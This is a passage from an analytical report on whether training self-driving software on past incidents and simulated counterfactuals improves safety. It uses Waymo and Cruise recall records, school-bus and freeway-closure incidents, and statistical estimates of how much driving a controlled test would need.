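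The team also tested the policies in a real car at a proving ground in Heihe, feeding virtual traffic into its perception system. The share of situations with a time to collision below 2 s rose from 0.60% to 34.97%. This figure measures how dangerous the virtual traffic was, not how well the car drove. It also doesn't show that the situations were solvable, because that depends on speed and grip as well. A policy trained with GA2AD had the fewest near-collisions and made the most evasive manoeuvres of those tested, but Liu and colleagues give no counts for either.

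### Checks before training

Developers could run six checks on a counterfactual data set before training on it. Published studies apply some of them, usually one or two at a time.

- The simulator reproduces the recording when nothing changes. Yang and colleagues tested this for the ego vehicle's path by giving ReSim the action that the human took.
- A changed action leads to the right outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared predictions with a second run of the same scene, for one second of scripted traffic. For simple cases, a calculated stopping distance would also do.
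- The lesson survives the missing facts. Written reports often leave out speeds, so developers should vary them widely and discard any lesson that depends on one guess. Waymo's researchers did this for uncertain traffic lights, and Safa and colleagues varied speeds over a narrow range.
- The outcome responds to its cause and to nothing irrelevant. Avilés and colleagues tested whether their models linked the action to the collision. Oh and Lee tested the other half by removing irrelevant objects from videos.
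- Each dangerous behaviour has a weight based on how often it happens. NeuralNDE matched the crash rate of one roundabout, and Feng and colleagues weighted their safety tests, but neither group trained a driving policy on the result.
- At least one action avoids the crash. *From Attacks to Curricula* uses a rule-based driver for this. The NVIDIA team kept only crashes that some plan on its list could avoid, and XMind and CounterPlay also look for an action that works.

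The last check is the most common among studies that trained or improved a driving system, probably because a simulator can do it automatically. But it depends on the second check, because if the simulated brakes are too strong, some unavoidable crashes will look avoidable.

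## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Robotaxi fleets drive millions of miles a week in real traffic, so their driving should show whether a software change made after an incident prevents similar incidents. Public files describe what went wrong in several cases, but not how the companies trained the corrected software.

### How an incident becomes a software update

Waymo described its process in a December 2025 account of its technology. A model called the Critic searches the fleet's recordings for poor driving. Waymo generates a better alternative for each event and trains its driving software on these alternatives. It then tests the updated software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version after it passes the company's safety process.

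In February 2026, Waymo described a world model built on Genie 3, a general world simulator from Google DeepMind. Engineers can give the car a different path through a recorded scene, rearrange the other road users, or change the weather with a written instruction. The model produces matching camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Neither account gives the number of real incidents used in training, their weight relative to ordinary driving, or how often the simulator predicts the wrong outcome.

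Recall files provide more concrete evidence. When a company finds a safety defect in its driving software, it reports the defect to NHTSA and usually sends the cars an update. The report must describe the fault, the events that revealed it and the remedy.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past.

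Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes moved off while a school bus's stop arm was still out. Its software includes features that keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off.

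| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it, the first event Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a similar event in Atlanta |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
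| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a new inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The fix came eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

The school district soon concluded that the fix had failed. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from Austin ISD's lawyers, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. But all 19 happened by 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout lasted until 17 November, so the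 cars in those five violations may still have had the old software.

Old software cannot explain the later violations. The total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. If each ticket represents one violation, there were six in the 16 weeks after the rollout, compared with 19 in the 12 weeks before 14 November. Allowing three weeks for school holidays, the weekly rate fell by about 70%. If the true rate had not changed, a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The fix, or something else that changed around the same time, probably prevented many violations but not all of them.

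NHTSA's findings look worse. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rate could still have fallen, because the period after the fix may be much longer. For example, if there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 60 in the 40 weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, from the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), notes that the real totals are confidential and quotes Waymo as saying that the company has received no citations since March.

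The violations also seem to have had several causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all, which is a different failure from stopping and then moving off. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the test as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". There were two or three more violations after the test.

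A human mistake caused a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was loading students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the encounter on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

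These events call for different remedies:

- The recalled fault was probably not due to missing data, since the cars recognised the buses and began to stop. The software predicted the bus's intentions wrongly and gave too much priority to getting out of its way. Waymo's report doesn't specify whether the company corrected this by retraining a network or by changing a rule.
- Cars that never stopped may not have recognised the signals. The December data collection suggests that Waymo suspected a gap in its data, but doesn't establish that there was one.
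- The January failure was mostly outside the driving policy. Training the policy to stop would have changed nothing, because the car had already stopped. Better recognition of the signals might have made the question unnecessary.

The fault behind the recall is also a real example of what Liu called the seesaw problem, because a change to one part of the software exposed a failure in another. Replaying old school-bus encounters with the August release might have revealed the fault if the simulation had kept the bus waiting long enough.

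Travis Pickford of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The district's buses record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. Because every Waymo car runs much the same software, one can count the 25 tickets as repeat offenses by one driver or as a tiny share of the total. Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the number of violations per bus encountered, which nobody has published.

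### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. In its report to NHTSA, the company blamed the collision detection software, which had classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had filmed the woman's legs throughout, but the software had not kept track of her.

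Cruise's training data probably contained little or nothing like this, although the company never published its contents. The decision to move also came from a collision-response system rather than ordinary route planning, so the failure was at least partly outside the policy. More of the usual crash scenes would not have helped. A policy trained in a simulator that ends each drive at the first collision cannot learn there what happens if the car moves afterwards.

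Cruise estimated that the old software might cause a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 to 100 million miles. To show on the road with 95% confidence that an update had lowered that rate, cars would have to drive at least 30 to 300 million miles without such a crash. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023 and never returned them to service, so the only evidence for its fix comes from tests.

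### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. The following spring, its cars started driving into roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or ramps | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | restricted freeway driving there |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | left all freeways on 19 May, updated the software from 16 June, returned on 25 June |
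| 1 October to 6 November | at least 8 | updated the software on 6 November |
| A few days later | 3 | filed another recall on 19 November |

The spring counts come from The Washington Times's (2026) account of the recall report. The dates of the June update come from the recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Wilkins (2026) describes the autumn events in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways days before the November recall, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. That recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A second recall that day covered cars that did not stay stopped for police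 hand signals.

The June update did not end the problem, though it may have fixed the particular situations seen in the spring. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth. There is also no count of the closures the cars avoided, so we cannot tell whether the rate of incidents went up or down.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. If the software did not recognise the cones and signs, training on more recordings of roadworks could help. If it recognised them but gave more weight to avoiding something else, extra recordings would help only if the training also penalised entering a closed lane more heavily. The school-bus fault resembled this second case, in that one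 reasonable aim overrode a more important one.

These events also came in clusters, with five cars on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, so the 13 spring events provide much less information than 13 independent ones would. For the same reason, a month without such events after an update may only mean that the fleet met no difficult closures.

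### Why a low crash rate does not settle the matter

The IIHS study found that Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it compared a complete service with people, not training methods with each other. A service with a low overall crash rate can also still have a specific fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced the school-bus recall in the same statement in which it claimed its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

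If a fleet's crash rate falls after its operator starts training on incidents, other changes the operator made during the same months may explain the fall. Waymo's files show how many such changes there can be.

Some changes have nothing to do with learning. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled its software because on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detected a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA describes the interim remedy as tighter weather limits on the service and updated maps. If fewer cars then drove into floods, that could be entirely because fewer cars went near them.

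A fleet's crash rate also depends on where it drives. Suppose a fleet has 2 crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways. If it drives half its miles on each, its overall rate is 1.25. If freeways grow to three-quarters of its miles, the rate falls 30%, to 0.875, even though the cars drive the same way. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways, stopped, and started again within eight months, so its mix of street and freeway miles must have shifted repeatedly.

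Remote support can quickly change how a fleet behaves. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars, running the same driving software as that morning, asked remote staff to confirm that they could cross junctions with dark traffic signals. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that from about 5 pm there were far more requests than usual, and replies slowed while the cars waited.

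Sensors also differ between generations of car, and a single release can combine several changes. The November 2025 school-bus fix, for example, came with "other enhancements" to behaviour around buses. No operator has published a comparison in which it removed only the incident-based training, so the fleet records cannot show how much of the low crash rate comes from that training.

### What a public test would need

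NHTSA has already asked Waymo for much of the necessary information. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and whether remote staff were involved. It also covers the date and purpose of every relevant change and the vehicles affected. Anyone with those answers could calculate violations per encounter for each version.

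The public may never see such answers. NHTSA sent Waymo a similar list of questions after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces under the questions about versions, tests and software changes are blank. Waymo did publicise an estimate, reported by Education Week (2026), that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It said its own car was going under 6 mph at impact. Checking that comparison requires knowing Waymo's assumptions, especially how fast the imagined driver was going when the child appeared.

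Even complete answers would only allow comparisons between whole releases. To isolate the effect of incident-based training, an operator would have to train two versions with the same code and the same amount of training, one on incidents and their counterfactuals and the other on an equal number of ordinary recordings. The operator would then randomly assign the versions to cars with the same sensors, maps and remote support, and run those cars in the same places during the same weeks.

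Keeping a less safe version on the road for comparison would be hard to justify, but companies already release updates in stages. Waymo's school-bus fix took 12 days to reach every car. If an operator chose the order at random, it could compare updated and waiting cars at almost no extra risk, although 12 days would be too short to compare rare events. The operator could also run the comparison version in the background, where it plans but does not control the car. This would show whether that version would have moved off while a school bus's stop arm was still out, but not what would have happened next.

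How much driving a test needs depends heavily on what it counts. The table gives rough figures for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The school-bus rates are invented, and the crash rate is the cautious IIHS figure for Waymo.

| Event | Rate with the old version | Improvement | Needed for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | 1 in 100 encounters | half | 4,700 encounters |
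| Passing a stopped school bus | 1 in 1,000 encounters | half | 47,000 encounters |
| Crash that people might report to the police | 1.28 per million miles | half | 37 million miles |
| Crash that people might report to the police | 1.28 per million miles | a tenth | 1.2 billion miles |

If the two versions together drive two million miles a week, the test in the last row would take more than 20 years. Specific events are much more practical to test. For clustered events such as freeway closures, the analysis should compare the two versions at each closure instead of treating every car as independent.

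Where possible, someone other than the operator should count the failures. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it can record violations that a company might overlook. But the district's tickets don't cover encounters in which a Waymo car stopped properly, so a test would need the company's logs for those.

The test should also count new problems. A version that stopped for every parked bus would never pass one illegally, but it might cause crashes. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software after unexpected hard braking led to rear-end collisions, and NHTSA counted four crashes in its investigation. Testers would have to keep counting through later releases, because the school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed how its software predicted the behavior of other road users.
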